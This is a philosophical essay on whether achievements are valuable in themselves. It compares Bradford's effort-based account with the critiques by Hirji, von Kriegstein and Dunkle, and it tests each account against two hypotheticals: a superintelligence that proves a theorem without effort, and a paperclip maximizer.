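# Difficulty, competence and the worth of goals in the value of superintelligent achievement

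## What is an achievement, and why might it be good in itself?

In moral philosophy, an achievement is something difficult that an agent succeeds in doing through its own ability, such as running a marathon, proving a theorem or writing a novel. Many philosophers think achievements are good in themselves, apart from their results, and list them alongside pleasure, knowledge and friendship. Detailed theories of achievement are recent. *Review of Gwen Bradford* (von Kriegstein, 2016) notes that Roderick Chisholm's 1968 summary of the Western tradition's intrinsic goods did not include achievement. Gwen Bradford, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, gave the fullest theory in her book *Achievement* (2015), and several of her critics have tried to repair it.

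The examples in this literature are mostly climbers, violinists and novelists. Two imaginary cases take the idea well beyond them.

Suppose a superintelligence, an agent that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, proves a famous theorem that mathematicians have failed to prove for a century. It does this about as easily as an adult adds two and two. The mathematicians are delighted to have the proof, but has the machine achieved anything if nothing about the task was hard for it?

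Suppose a maximizer, an agent that takes the most efficient means to as much as possible of one thing, spends millions of years turning whole galaxies into paperclips. Assume that the galaxies were lifeless and that nobody minds their loss. No human project comes close to this one in skill or scale. Is it a great achievement or a colossal waste of ingenuity?

According to Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with almost any goal. If this is right, a highly intelligent agent could have a trivial end, one whose realisation has little or no value in itself and is not bad in itself. For example, working out which plan yields the most paperclips is a purely factual problem, and an agent could solve it brilliantly without asking whether paperclips are worth having.

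### Bradford's definition

For Bradford, an achievement is a difficult process that ends in a product, which the agent competently brings about. The product can be a separate thing that outlasts the work, like a novel, or it can be the activity itself, as when a pianist plays a sonata. Having a process and a product is not enough. *Featured Philosop-her*, a short statement of her theory for a blog series, gives the example of an acorn growing into an oak, which has both but is not an achievement.

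The case for requiring difficulty rests on examples where the same feat is an achievement only for those who find it hard. Tying shoelaces is not an achievement for most adults, but it is for Jim, a man with one arm in Bradford's example, because it is much harder for him. Similarly, reaching the summit of Mount Everest by helicopter is not an achievement for the passenger, because riding there removes the difficulty. The pilot's case is different. Bradford notes in *Failure* (2025) that flying a helicopter to the summit is so hard that only one person had done it when she wrote.

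The shoelace case makes difficulty relative to the agent, and Bradford measures it by the effort the agent puts in. This is already a problem for the theorem prover, which by stipulation produced its proof without strain. The problem is an inference from Bradford's definition, since her own examples are people.

Difficulty alone doesn't make something an achievement. *Not Always Worth the Effort* (Hirji 2018) explains that, on Bradford's view, someone who unwittingly stumbles on the cure for cancer does enormous good, but the cure isn't her achievement because she hasn't caused it in the right kind of way. In another of Bradford's examples, Charlie, who has never golfed, swings wildly while facing the wrong direction, and a bird catches the ball in mid-air and drops it in the hole. Charlie's hole-in-one isn't an achievement, even though a hole-in-one is hard to get.

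The requirement of competent causation handles these cases. The agent must bring about the result through its own skill or understanding, which for Bradford means having some grasp of what it is doing. She still allows for luck, since the development of penicillin involved plenty of it, and so does winning a race against many very good runners. For that reason, she rejects the simpler proposal that an achiever's method must be reliable.

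Bradford explains in *Failure* that she deliberately left goals out of the definition, because inventions and discoveries often turn out to be things nobody was aiming at. Her semi-fictional version of Alexander Graham Bell sets out to build a hearing aid and ends up with the telephone. A hard and competent attempt can therefore be an achievement even if it misses its goal, whereas peeling a banana is a success but not an achievement. Hassan (2015), in *Gwen Bradford, Achievement*, lists attaining one's goal as the first of her conditions, but Bradford states explicitly in her later paper that it isn't one.

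Bradford's definition doesn't require the product of an achievement to be any good, so making paperclips can qualify. If turning galaxies into paperclips is hard for the maximizer, and the maximizer knows what it is doing, the project is an achievement. Whether it is a valuable one depends on where the value of achievements comes from.

### Is an achievement worth only what it produces?

The obvious answer is that achievements are good because they produce good things. Curing cancer would be a great achievement because a cure would be so good to have. Bradford calls the general claim that an achievement is worth exactly what its product is worth the Simple Product View. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Intrinsic Value of Achievements* (2017) describes the respectable intuition behind it, that time spent on something worthless isn't worthwhile, however hard the work was. The view would also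 settle both opening cases. The proof would be worth whatever a proof of that theorem is worth, however much effort it took, and the paperclips would be worth nothing.

Bradford (2012), in *The Value of Achievements*, argued that an achievement's value can't come entirely from its product. The argument relies mainly on two examples.

Climbing Everest, for example, is a great achievement. Its product, on the most natural reading, is that somebody is standing on the summit, and that has little or no value. So the Simple Product View implies that the climb is worth little or nothing, which is hard to believe. Worse, a helicopter passenger ends up in the same place, so if only the product matters, climbing when one could have flown is wasted effort.

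A defender of the product view can reply that the climb itself is the product, and that the climb is what has value. Bradford asks in response why the climb is valuable. Presumably it is valuable because it displays tenacity, strength or courage, and she thinks any such explanation implicitly appeals to difficulty. That last step is open to challenge, because a climb might also be valuable as a display of skill, and it isn't obvious that skill requires effort. But a defender who argues this way has placed the value in how the climber reached the top, which leaves very little of what made the product view attractive.

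The other example concerns two novelists. Smith has the usual writer's block, months of work that he can't use, pressure from his editor, and some good days. Jones has all of that, but his house also burns down with several months' work on the novel inside, his dog dies, his wife leaves him, and he suffers from a depression that can make an ordinary day agonizing. He finishes anyway, and Bradford stipulates that the two novels are equally good. She expects readers to agree that Jones's achievement is greater. The quality of the novels can't explain the difference, but Jones's was harder to write, and she concludes that difficulty itself adds value.

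Hassan accepts that the process matters but doubts that every hardship counts. Plot and prose are difficulties of novel-writing itself, whereas a house fire is an obstacle that happens to get in the way. Tennis players who have to use terrible racquets on a rundown court face a harder match, but he doesn't think they earn extra admiration for it. Similarly, weightlifters who want a harder task add weight to the bar rather than numb their fingers.

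This seems right, and it makes Jones a poor example, but it doesn't rescue the product view. If we change the story so that Jones's extra struggles are all with the plot, most people will presumably still think that he achieved more than Smith. The review of Bradford's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews has a clearer case, in which the product is clearly valuable. Someone who gained all the knowledge in a dissertation from a magic pill would know as much as the person who wrote it, but would still lack something that the writer has.

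### The will, and why effort might be good

It is still odd that difficulty should be the source of this value, since people mostly try to avoid it. In *Failure*, Bradford reviews the standard theories of what is good for people and finds that most of them do little to explain it. Hedonists, who hold that only pleasure is good in itself, can cite the relief and satisfaction that follow a hard task. But it is far from clear that every worthwhile achievement brings more pleasure than pain, and a hedonist has no way to rank a real achievement above a perfect illusion of one. If the good is getting what one wants, an achievement is good because it satisfies a desire, but that doesn't explain why a satisfaction that took great effort should be worth more than an easy one. Simply adding achievement to a list of goods doesn't explain this either.

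Bradford's own answer comes from perfectionism, the theory that developing and exercising certain central capacities, such as reason, is good in itself. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021) distinguishes two senses of the term. The broad sense covers anyone who lists objective goods, such as knowledge and the achievement of difficult goals. The narrow sense adds that these goods are good because they develop capacities fundamental to human nature. Bradford is a perfectionist in the narrow sense.

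Her innovation is to count the will, which she takes to include the ability to exert effort, among those capacities. A difficult activity is one that takes a lot of effort, so doing it exercises the will to a high degree. If exercising a central capacity is good, then doing difficult things is good, whatever comes of them. She argues similarly for the other half of the definition, since bringing something about competently exercises reason, which nearly all perfectionists since Aristotle have counted as a central capacity.

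Bradford treats the will as a central human capacity, on a par with reason. In von Kriegstein's summary, her test for such a capacity is that its exercise is nearly universal and nearly inevitable in human life, and that it seems worthwhile on reflection. The will is clearly exercised nearly universally, but von Kriegstein is less sure that it passes the rest of the test as easily as she thinks. He suspects that some readers will agree with her because they have in mind Kant's good will, which is excellent when it chooses in accordance with the moral law, whereas Bradford's notion is closer to Nietzsche's will to power. The difference matters for the paperclip maximizer, although neither author has that case in mind. If a will is excellent only when it chooses well, then what an agent is trying to do affects how good the trying is. On Bradford's account, effort exercises the will just as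 fully when its goal is worthless.

Bradford also claims that effort and competence are worth more together than apart. Philosophers call such a whole an organic unity. In notation that is not hers, let W be the value of exercising the will in an activity, R the value of exercising reason in it, and U the extra value of the two working together in one process with one result. An achievement then has the value W + R + U. Someone who spends the afternoon holding a heavy rock over her head and the evening on a chess problem she finds easy might get the same W and R, but she would not get U.

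The formula also makes the superintelligence's problem more precise. A brilliant proof that took no effort has a W of zero, and U is zero too because reason has nothing to combine with. R may still be very large. By inference, the effortless prover could have done something of considerable perfectionist value, but it would lack the parts that set achievements apart from other exercises of reason.

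### What is good about it, and for whom

People conflate several judgments when they talk about achievement. One is whether something is an achievement at all. Von Kriegstein stresses that Bradford's definition is purely descriptive, so an art heist can be an achievement, and calling it one doesn't imply that it was good in any way. Another is how valuable something is as an achievement. Bradford calls this its essential value, and it comes from the difficulty, the competence and the union of the two. A third is how good the whole thing is overall, including its product and anything else good or bad about it.

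Hirji illustrates the gap with two songwriters. Taylor and Katy work equally hard and equally competently, and each writes the best songs she can. Taylor has far more talent, so her songs are beautiful and Katy's are mediocre. On Bradford's account, their achievements have the same essential value. Taylor's songs delight millions of people, which makes her achievement better overall but not better as an achievement.

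The distinction also helps Bradford answer the objection that, if difficulty adds value, a cancer researcher should ignore all previous studies and turn down funding to make her eventual cure a greater achievement. Bradford accepts that the cure would be a greater achievement, but achievement is one good among others and often not the most pressing. The cure would arrive years late, and the suffering in the meantime would far outweigh the added value of the achievement.

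When these judgments are made separately, the effortless proof may not be an achievement at all but still be a very good thing to have happened, because the theorem matters. The paperclip project may well be an achievement, conceivably one with a great deal of essential value. Since the paperclips themselves add nothing, that would be about all the value the project had.

When philosophers call achievements good in themselves, some mean that achievements make the achiever's life go better, and others mean that the world is better for containing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) records the belief that great achievements in art and science have value beyond any effect on human lives. It also distinguishes a life high in well-being from an excellent life, which may require considerable sacrifice from the person who leads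 it. Bradford (2016) observes that people can sacrifice their well-being for an achievement. If that is ever worthwhile for some reason other than making them better off, then perhaps achievement is an intrinsic good in its own right, or a source of meaning in life.

In human cases the two kinds of value mostly occur together, and it matters little which of them a theory is about. In a machine, one could exist without the other. If a maximizer has no well-being, no quantity of paperclips can make its life go better, but a universe with so much skilled effort might still be better than one without it.

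## Is a success that costs no effort an achievement?

Bradford requires achievements to be difficult and measures difficulty by the agent's own effort, which seems to rule out an effortless success. Dunkle (2019), in *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value*, breaks this account into four claims: that difficulty is a degree of effort, that effort is a basic feature of first-person experience and comes in amounts, that the relevant effort is that of the agent who does the task, and that the amount of intense effort must exceed the average for that class of activity. Dunkle would rather measure difficulty by the effort that competitors would need, but his summary of Bradford is fair.

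### From effort to difficulty

A task can be difficult because it is physically demanding, calls for several skills at once, or depends on other people's cooperation. Bradford thinks each of these makes a task difficult only by making it take effort. As von Kriegstein recounts in his review of her book, she points out that a conversation in one's native language is very complex but not at all difficult, whereas holding a heavy rock overhead for a couple of minutes is difficult but not complex. So an intricate proof isn't necessarily difficult to find. If proving the famous theorem takes the superintelligence no more effort than small talk takes us, then it is easy for the superintelligence, even if the proof runs to thousands of pages.

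Bradford doesn't analyse effort any further, because she assumes we all know what it is from our own experience. Von Kriegstein thinks this leaves her account incomplete. Bradford sometimes writes as though effort always means overcoming some inner resistance, but people in a state of flow are too absorbed to need to force themselves, and they still seem to put in a great deal of effort. If effort requires resistance, their work is effortless, but if it doesn't, it is less clear why effort should be an exercise of the will. The same choice arises for a machine that commits enormous resources to a problem and has no inner resistance to overcome. For now, we assume that a machine can feel effort at all.

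A task is difficult only relative to an agent, because the effort that matters is the agent's own. Both Bradford and the philosopher Alex Guerrero make this point with aliens, as von Kriegstein notes in *On Being Difficult* (2019). For any task that seems difficult, we can imagine a member of some alien race who would find it easy. The superintelligence is in effect one of those aliens. When people call Everest difficult to climb, they mean difficult for some group, usually human beings, even if they don't name it.

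If difficulty were total effort, watching mindless television for long enough would be more difficult than a short, exhausting climb. Bradford compares this to the repugnant conclusion in population ethics, that a large enough number of lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller number of excellent ones. To avoid this, she counts only effort above some threshold of intensity and measures it in "intense eff-minutes", a phrase that *Agents and Achievement*, a paper on her book, quotes.

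Suppose, with invented numbers, that effort ranges in intensity from 0 to 10 and only the part above 5 counts. One eff-minute is one minute of effort at an intensity of 1.

| Task | Intensity | All effort (eff-minutes) | Effort that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten easy hours | 2 | 1,200 | 0 |
| One hard hour | 8 | 480 | 180 |
| A billion easy years | 2 | about 1 quadrillion | 0 |
| A billion years just over the threshold | 5.1 | about 2.7 quadrillion | about 53 trillion |

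Without the threshold, the ten easy hours contain more than twice as much effort as the hard one. With it, they contain none that counts. (If all the effort in an intense minute counted, and not just the part above 5, the hard hour would score 480 and the easy hours still nothing.)

Under Bradford's threshold, a project that never requires intense effort has zero difficulty, however long or large it is. For a maximizer that never strains, turning every galaxy within reach into paperclips would therefore be less difficult than tying one's shoelaces with one hand is for a person. Bradford doesn't draw this conclusion.

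The bottom row of the table suggests that a lot depends on where the threshold lies. Raising the intensity from 2 to 5.1 takes the project from no difficulty to far more than any human has ever faced. Von Kriegstein compares Bradford's solution to critical-level utilitarianism, which counts only well-being above a certain level. Bradford's solution has a similar limitation, because although it deals with the television, a long enough stretch of effort just above the threshold can still outweigh any short ordeal. As Dunkle notes, Bradford doesn't state precisely how to set the threshold. This omission matters for an agent that can keep going for a billion years, though it is probably harmless for marathons.

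An activity is difficult when the intense effort it takes exceeds the average for activities of its kind by a sufficient margin. If IE(a) is the intense effort that activity *a* takes, and d is the average for its kind plus that margin, then *a* is difficult exactly when IE(a) > d. Marathons take more intense effort than board games, so d is higher for marathons. An hour of activity that takes 180 units of intense effort would be difficult if d were 150, but not if d were 200.

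Any activity belongs to many kinds, though. Backgammon can be compared with other board games or with other Sunday afternoon activities, such as running. Von Kriegstein finds it curious that whether something is an achievement should depend on how the person assessing it happens to classify it. The classification makes no difference for an effortless success, because zero effort isn't above average for any kind of activity.

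Bradford rejects the idea that difficulty is a percentage of the agent's maximum effort, so on her account the small fraction of its powers that the superintelligence uses is not what makes the proof easy. In her example, Betty and Steph run the same distance at the same pace, with Betty at 60 percent of her maximum effort and Steph at 80 percent of hers. Bradford thinks Betty's spare capacity doesn't affect how difficult her run is, and only means that she could do something more difficult. She adds a story in which a fairy godmother multiplies Betty's capacity by ten for five minutes, without Betty noticing. Betty carries on exactly as before, and it would be odd if her run had become much less difficult.

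By the same reasoning, a superintelligence that strained hard at a task would be doing something difficult even if it had a million times more effort in reserve. *Agents and Achievement* objects that the fairy story is impossible. How hard a run feels depends on how close the runner is to her maximum, so the same run would feel easier to someone with ten times the capacity. If this is true of minds in general, an agent with vast reserves would feel almost no effort at anything we asked of it, and the theorem would be easy for it whichever way we measure difficulty.

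### The virtuoso

Bradford discusses a human case of effortless success, in which the violinist Jascha Heifetz plays Paganini's famously complex caprices without mistakes or effort. On her account, this isn't an achievement for him. Hirji points out that, on this account, his performance also seems to be worth less than that of a mediocre amateur who blunders through the same piece with great effort. Most people would presumably say the opposite. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard, whom von Kriegstein quotes, observes that we are happy to call a success an achievement when it displays enough skill, even if it was easy. For example, a tricky putt that Tiger Woods sinks with ease is still an achievement.

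Bradford replies that the performance is an achievement because playing the caprices is difficult relative to talented violinists, even though it isn't an achievement *for Heifetz*. The same reply would work for the proof. The theorem is about as difficult as any theorem relative to human mathematicians, so they could call the proof a great achievement without implying that the machine had achieved anything.

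Von Kriegstein thinks this fails because Heifetz, not another violinist, played the caprices. Bradford accepts elsewhere that if nobody achieved something, there is no achievement. So the performance is either an achievement for Heifetz or not one at all, and the most she can say is that it would have been an achievement for some other violinist. Von Kriegstein compares the case to a boy who hates chocolate and has to eat a Snickers bar. Most children his age would enjoy it, but that doesn't mean his eating it involves a pleasure that isn't his.

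This seems right. Even if the looser way of talking is acceptable, it doesn't help explain the achievement's value. Dunkle notes that, on Bradford's account, difficulty relative to other people adds nothing to the value of an achievement for the person who does it. That is because the account values difficulty for exercising the will, and the other violinists' wills weren't involved.

A more promising reply is that Heifetz's real achievement was becoming a virtuoso, which took years of hard work, and the performance is just something he can now do as a result. Bradford similarly says that learning to drive is an achievement, but driving on an ordinary day, once you know how, is not. If practice can make driving too easy to be an achievement, it may do the same for playing Paganini.

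Hirji agrees that the training is an achievement but thinks the performance is a further one. A violinist who trains for years, practises a piece for months, and then injures his wrist before the concert seems to have achieved less than if he had gone on stage and played the piece with ease. The training can't explain the difference, because it is the same in both cases. Bradford could say that the difference is the chance to please an audience, which is good but isn't part of the essential value of an achievement. But we would probably still think the injured violinist had achieved less if the concert had been planned for an empty hall.

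Dunkle compares two painters, Helga and Liam, who have had identical careers for several years and have both become patient, methodical artists. This year Helga paints something so innovative that it will start a new movement, and it comes more easily than her work usually does. Liam works just as methodically but produces nothing comparable. It is hard to deny that Helga has achieved more. But if the only achievement were becoming a patient artist, their achievements would be equal. Liam's might even be greater, since he may have had worse habits to overcome, such as waiting for inspiration and drinking to bring it on. Similarly, von Kriegstein is sure that some semi-professional soccer player worked as hard as Lionel Messi and ended up mediocre.

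Original work raises another problem for the practice reply. A violinist practises roughly what he will perform, so it is natural to look for the missing effort in his practice, but a novelist doesn't rehearse the novel. Dunkle imagines Sofía, a novelist who writes in a state of flow every day and finishes the first draft of her most acclaimed book in two months. He also imagines Irmin, a composer who finds a new approach to popular music while improvising with a bass player and calls the whole process effortless. These cases are invented but plausible, and they make it harder to treat Heifetz as an isolated exception.

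Dunkle also finds it odd that getting good at something should make later successes worth less. A child who has learned to ride her bicycle no longer achieves much by riding around the block. But suppose a professional became so good that she completed the Tour of Flanders, a long one-day race, just as easily. Would it stop being an achievement for her? On Bradford's account, competence normally adds to the value of an achievement, but enough competence removes the effort, and a success without effort is not an achievement.

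Wongsamut (2025), in *Ethics of Genetic Enhancement and Diminished Achievements*, defends Bradford by counting past effort towards the present performance. The skilled violinist has probably struggled far more over the years than the amateur, so his performance is the product of greater difficulty. This gives the right answer about Heifetz, but it seems to apply too widely. Heifetz brings the same history to everything he plays, so even his performance of a nursery tune would count as the product of great difficulty.

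Wongsamut adds that Bradford allows great skill to contribute value alongside difficulty. That helps if the virtuoso makes some effort, though less than the amateur. But if his performance isn't difficult at all, there is no achievement for the skill to improve.

The practice reply gives little reason to count the theorem prover's successes as achievements. A machine that had struggled to acquire its abilities might have one achievement even if it never struggled again. But if it came into existence with those abilities, or acquired them as easily as it now uses them, there is no past effort to credit it with, and any struggle was presumably its designers'.

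### Ease as a sign of perfected skill

Hirji thinks the virtuoso's ease is part of what makes the performance an achievement, so we don't need to look for hidden effort in it.

She asks us to compare two performances by the same violinist. In the first, he easily plays a tune so simple that it would challenge only a beginner, and he takes no special pride in it. In the second, after months of practice, he plays an extremely complex piece with ease. He would naturally be proud of this performance, partly because he didn't struggle. If he had trained less, he might have hit all the same notes laboriously, and the performance would have been a lesser expression of his ability as a musician.

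Aristotle distinguished the virtuous person from someone who is merely self-controlled. Both see what they ought to do and do it, but the virtuous person wants to do it and takes pleasure in it, while the self-controlled person has to fight a strong desire to do something else. Aristotle thought the virtuous person was the better moral agent, even though she makes less effort.

Philosophers in the Kantian tradition have challenged this ranking, and Hirji doesn't rely on it. She claims that we will pick the self-controlled person if we are asking who exercised more willpower, and the virtuous person if we are asking who has more fully developed her capacity for moral action. A perfectionist can't treat willpower as all that matters.

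This is awkward for Bradford because she defends the value of effort on perfectionist grounds. The will is only one of several capacities, and strain in exercising many of the others is a sign that the agent hasn't fully developed them. She can reply that Heifetz's playing still exercises reason, so it may have plenty of perfectionist value even though it isn't an achievement. The disagreement may then be partly about what to call the performance, but it is also about value, because on her account the performance still lacks the value that effort would have added.

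Hirji keeps the rest of Bradford's definition but replaces the difficulty requirement with a requirement that the process test the limit of one of the agent's perfectionist capacities. She leaves a full list of these capacities for other work, but suggests practical reason, theoretical reason, creativity and physical ability, and says the will could plausibly be added. The same performance can be an achievement with respect to one capacity but not another. The virtuoso's playing is a great musical achievement but not an achievement of perseverance. The novelists Jones and Smith are equal as writers, but Jones, who wrote through a house fire and a depression, outdoes Smith in force of will.

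Using a capacity differs from testing its limit. A professional athlete uses her physical abilities when she walks across a room, but she uses them far more fully when she runs a record-breaking marathon. Hirji takes the limit to be the agent's own, which preserves Bradford's insight that running ten miles is an achievement for some people and not for others. A marathon just short of the record is still an achievement, and the closer an activity comes to the agent's limit, the more valuable it is, other things being equal. Hirji admits that what counts as testing a limit is vague, but points out that how much effort is sufficient on Bradford's account is just as vague.

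Hirji distinguishes the limit of what an agent can do now from the limit of what she could do with a fully developed capacity. An aspiring violinist achieves something when he first plays a simple piece flawlessly, because it is near the limit of his present ability. But the most valuable achievements reflect a fully developed capacity.

Hirji's account and Bradford's diverge when something interferes with an ability. Suppose Taylor, the gifted songwriter, suffers a concussion and can write only mediocre songs while she recovers. She works through headaches and memory loss, and tries harder than the less talented Katy, whose songs are about as good. On Bradford's account, Taylor's achievement has more essential value than Katy's. Hirji agrees that Taylor's is the greater feat of will, but thinks it is worth less as a creative achievement because it doesn't fully express what Taylor is capable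 of.

Perhaps no one can be at the limit of an ability and at ease. If the violinist plays the complex piece without strain, he could presumably manage something slightly harder, so the complex piece isn't his limit. Hirji could answer that a limit isn't always the hardest task someone can barely complete, since playing a piece fluently may take a more developed skill than barely getting through a harder one. That is plausible for music and dance, where how one performs is a large part of the point. It is less obvious for mathematics, where being able to prove a theorem at all usually matters more than proving it gracefully.

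### The easy proof again

On Bradford's account, the superintelligence's proof isn't an achievement and so has no essential value, even though mathematicians spent a century on the theorem.

Hirji's account seems more favorable to the superintelligence because it doesn't exclude a success just for being easy, but it still requires an achievement to test the limit of some capacity. By stipulation, the superintelligence finds proving the famous theorem about as easy as an adult finds adding two and two, so the proof uses its theoretical reason without testing the limit. Hirji doesn't discuss machines, but since her virtuoso takes no pride in playing a simple tune, it is hard to see how she could count the easy proof as an achievement.

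The accounts disagree about effortless success at the edge of an agent's ability. Suppose the superintelligence effortlessly proves a theorem close to the limit of what it could ever prove. On Bradford's account, this is no more of an achievement than the easy proof, but on Hirji's it could be a very great one.

Similarly, if converting galaxies takes nearly all of the maximizer's planning and engineering ability, the project tests its limits even if it never strains. Hirji thinks the quality of the product sometimes matters too, which may count against paperclips. Setting that aside, her account could imply that the paperclip project is an achievement and that the proof of a theorem everyone wanted is not.

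Some readers will still feel that solving a problem no one else could solve is some kind of achievement, even if it took no effort. Philosophical Disquisitions describes a related puzzle from its author's student days. He solved mathematical problems by brute force, while a friend found simple and elegant solutions. He always thought the friend's work was more of an achievement, even though his own process was harder. He wonders whether finding the elegant method might have been harder after all.

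It isn't clear that Hirji's account does any better here. It implies that the plodding student achieved more than his friend if he was at the limit of his ability and his friend was well within his. Her description of the virtuoso may make this easy to miss, because she says that anyone with less talent, skill or practice would struggle to play the complex piece. But on her official account, what matters is how close the piece comes to the violinist's own limit. We have little need to separate these two standards for the best human violinists, since whatever comes near their limit is beyond almost everybody else. The distinction matters for a superintelligence, because a theorem can be beyond every human being and still be nowhere near the machine's limit.

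## Can a task be difficult because others would fail at it?

When mathematicians admire the superintelligence's proof, they are thinking about the century that they and their predecessors spent on the theorem, not how hard the machine worked. Some philosophers think this is a good way to measure difficulty. On their view, an effortless success can be a real achievement if other agents would have failed or struggled.

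For Bradford, an achievement has to be difficult for the achiever. Von Kriegstein points out that difficulty could instead be relative to some other person or, more plausibly, to adult humans in general. He thinks Bradford's choice makes her account oddly egalitarian, because it implies that a talent for soccer or mathematics never helps anyone achieve more difficult things.

### The odds of failure

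Von Kriegstein also doubts that difficulty always comes down to effort. Olympic diving ranks dives by difficulty, and the ranking doesn't match the physical effort they take. Concentration doesn't explain the ranking either, because even dives that need a diver's full concentration differ in difficulty. On the other hand, carrying all your furniture downstairs takes a lot of intense effort, but most people who try it succeed. He calls a task like this hard but not difficult.

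In another of his examples, a terminally ill boy wants his father to chop down a tree and make a bonfire of it, and his mother to hit two home runs in her weekend softball game. The father's task is harder, but the mother's is more difficult. If they both failed, we would excuse his mother more readily.

Requiring more skill would not by itself make the mother's task more difficult. A craftsman can truthfully tell a customer that a job will take a lot of work but isn't difficult for him, even though it takes great skill. According to von Kriegstein, he means that he is unlikely to fail.

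He proposes that an activity is difficult to the degree that an adult with average abilities would be likely to fail at it. We can write this difficulty as 1 − *p*, where *p* is the chance that such an adult would succeed. He offers this as a sketch that adds to Bradford's account rather than replacing it. A success can be an achievement because it took the agent a lot of effort or because most people would have failed, and he suspects that the greatest achievements are difficult in both ways. On this view, Heifetz's effortless performance of Paganini still counts as an achievement, though a lesser one than what Messi does with enormous effort.

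Hirji illustrates the proposal with two runners. A gifted athlete runs a record-breaking race, and a recreational runner who makes the same effort only just finishes. On Bradford's account, their achievements are equally difficult. But suppose an average adult has a 40 percent chance of finishing the race and practically no chance of breaking the record. Then finishing has a difficulty of 0.6 and breaking the record has a difficulty of almost 1. Since the two runners make the same effort, the gifted runner achieves more.

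Von Kriegstein (2017), in *Effort and Achievement*, takes effort to be the use of an agent's internal resources, physical or mental, and thinks the share the agent uses matters most. He compares a billionaire who gives a campaign $31 million, 1 percent of his wealth, with a man who gives $2,500, half of his. The billionaire makes the greater financial effort in one sense, but the other man does in another. If effort is a share of resources, a machine can make an effort without feeling any strain. But the easy proof uses only a tiny share of the superintelligence's resources, so it earns very little on the effort half of the view, and nearly all its credit has to come from the odds.

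### Why average adults?

Hardly any adult could prove the famous theorem, so the proof scores close to 1, the maximum difficulty, on this measure. But nearly everything else the superintelligence does scores about the same, so the measure can't distinguish the superintelligence's greatest successes from its routine ones. Suppose an average adult has a one in a trillion chance of proving the famous theorem and a one in a quadrillion chance of proving a much deeper one. The difficulties of the two proofs differ by less than one part in a trillion. Turning one galaxy into paperclips also scores almost 1, and so does turning a billion galaxies into paperclips.

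We could stretch the scale by counting the zeros, so that the famous theorem scores 12 and the deeper one 15. But this works only if an average adult has some chance of success. Von Kriegstein himself points out that some tasks are impossible for an agent because they are too difficult. If a theorem takes longer than a lifetime to read, an average adult has no chance of proving it, and all such theorems would tie.

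A similar problem arises for humans. One of his arguments against Bradford is that publishing in a highly selective philosophy journal is a greater achievement than publishing in a less selective one. An average adult would almost certainly fail at both. Philosophers would be a better comparison, and he says he isn't sure that average adults are the right group. But if the right group varies with the activity, we don't know which group to use for activities that only a superintelligence can do.

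A more basic question is why a human baseline should apply to an agent that isn't human. Von Kriegstein chooses it because it comes fairly close to one of the things we mean when we call achievements difficult. That may well be true, since humans are the ones who use the word, but it is a weaker reason to think that human abilities determine how valuable a machine's successes are.

A sparrow doesn't achieve something great whenever it leaves a branch, even though any adult who tried to fly by flapping their arms would fail. The sparrow's lack of understanding doesn't seem to explain this, because the ordinary flights of a bird that understood aerodynamics perfectly wouldn't seem to be great achievements either. The same seems true of a superintelligence doing routine mathematics.

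### Talent and circumstance

Some things are beyond the average adult for reasons that have nothing to do with ability. Most people can't afford a very expensive car, but a rich kid who buys one hasn't done anything difficult. The natural solution is to ask whether an average person with the same money could buy it. We can't treat Heifetz the same way, though, because an average person with his skill probably could play Paganini. Von Kriegstein therefore distinguishes internal endowments, such as talent, from external ones, such as wealth. Talent lets an agent do more difficult things, whereas wealth makes the things themselves less difficult.

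Hirji argues that the view still doesn't separate talent from circumstance. In her example, adapted from Virginia Woolf, William and Judith are equally gifted siblings in Elizabethan England. William goes to school and then to London, where he writes classics. Judith's family keeps her busy with chores and marries her off against her will, and she writes middling sonnets on scraps of paper.

If William's achievement is greater because an average person would have failed to write his classics, he gets credit for his schooling and free time as well as his talent. If we instead allow for circumstances, Judith's achievement is greater because so few people in her position would have written any sonnets. But then, as far as achievement goes, she is better off oppressed than she would have been with William's opportunities. Hirji finds both results hard to accept.

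Von Kriegstein could reply that we should treat William's opportunities like the rich kid's money. An average adult with the same schooling and free time still wouldn't have written the classics, so writing them remains very difficult. This reply seems to work for William's free time. It is less convincing for his schooling, which helped to create his skill as well as giving him an opportunity to use it.

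The line is even harder to draw for a machine. People can't buy bigger brains, but a superintelligence might be able to run on more processors, and it isn't clear whether these are more like talent or money. Its designers also supplied everything it started with. If we count all of that as external, we have to ask what an average adult could do with the same things, including the superintelligence itself. She could ask it for the proof, so the proof wouldn't be difficult. If we count all of it as internal, nothing the designers did makes the machine's tasks less difficult. Von Kriegstein doesn't discuss machines, and his distinction needs more work before it can settle which is right.

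### Combining effort and odds

A task can take one person great effort even though an average adult would be likely to succeed at it. Hirji's example is a recent amputee who runs a mile. Her disability counts in favor of her achievement if difficulty is measured by effort, but against it if difficulty is measured by the average adult's odds of success. Hirji finds this strange. She wouldn't consider it a greater achievement than the amputee's mile if an able-bodied person ran a half marathon with the same effort, and she doesn't see why being more gifted than average should be treated differently from being able-bodied.

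Dunkle worries more generally about how the two measures should interact. Suppose we compare the easy proof with the two runners, using invented scores between 0 and 1.

| Success | Effort | Odds | Sum | Product | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The easy proof | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Recreational runner | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.48 | 0.8 |
| Gifted runner | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

Von Kriegstein can't multiply the effort and odds scores, because Heifetz's effortless performance would then have no difficulty at all. He can't take the larger score either, because that would rank the gifted runner level with the easy proof, and he thinks the greatest achievements are difficult in both ways. Adding the scores fits what he says, but the ranking then depends on how much weight each one gets. The proof ranks above the recreational runner if and only if odds count more than twice as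 much as effort.

He doesn't tell us how to set the weights. For human achievements, we might be able to adjust the weights until they fit our judgments about enough cases. It is less clear what would guide us for an agent that always scores close to 0 on effort and close to 1 on odds.

### Dunkle's competition account

Dunkle uses only one scale. His account has four clauses:

- Difficulty is a degree of effort.
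- The effort that matters is what an average member of a reference class would exert in carrying out the activity.
- The reference class consists of agents who are engaged in similar activities or have been in the past.
- The activity is difficult only if it would take them sufficiently more effort than an average activity of that kind.

To apply this, let T be the effort an average competitor would need to get this result, and A the effort an average competitor puts into an average result of the same kind. The further T exceeds A, the greater the achievement. Suppose an average treasure hunter puts 1,000 hours into an average find but would need 5,000 hours to find a particular wreck. Someone who finds that wreck in 10 hours has done something very difficult, because T is five times A. Her own 10 hours don't enter into the calculation, and for Dunkle, it doesn't matter whether she was lucky.

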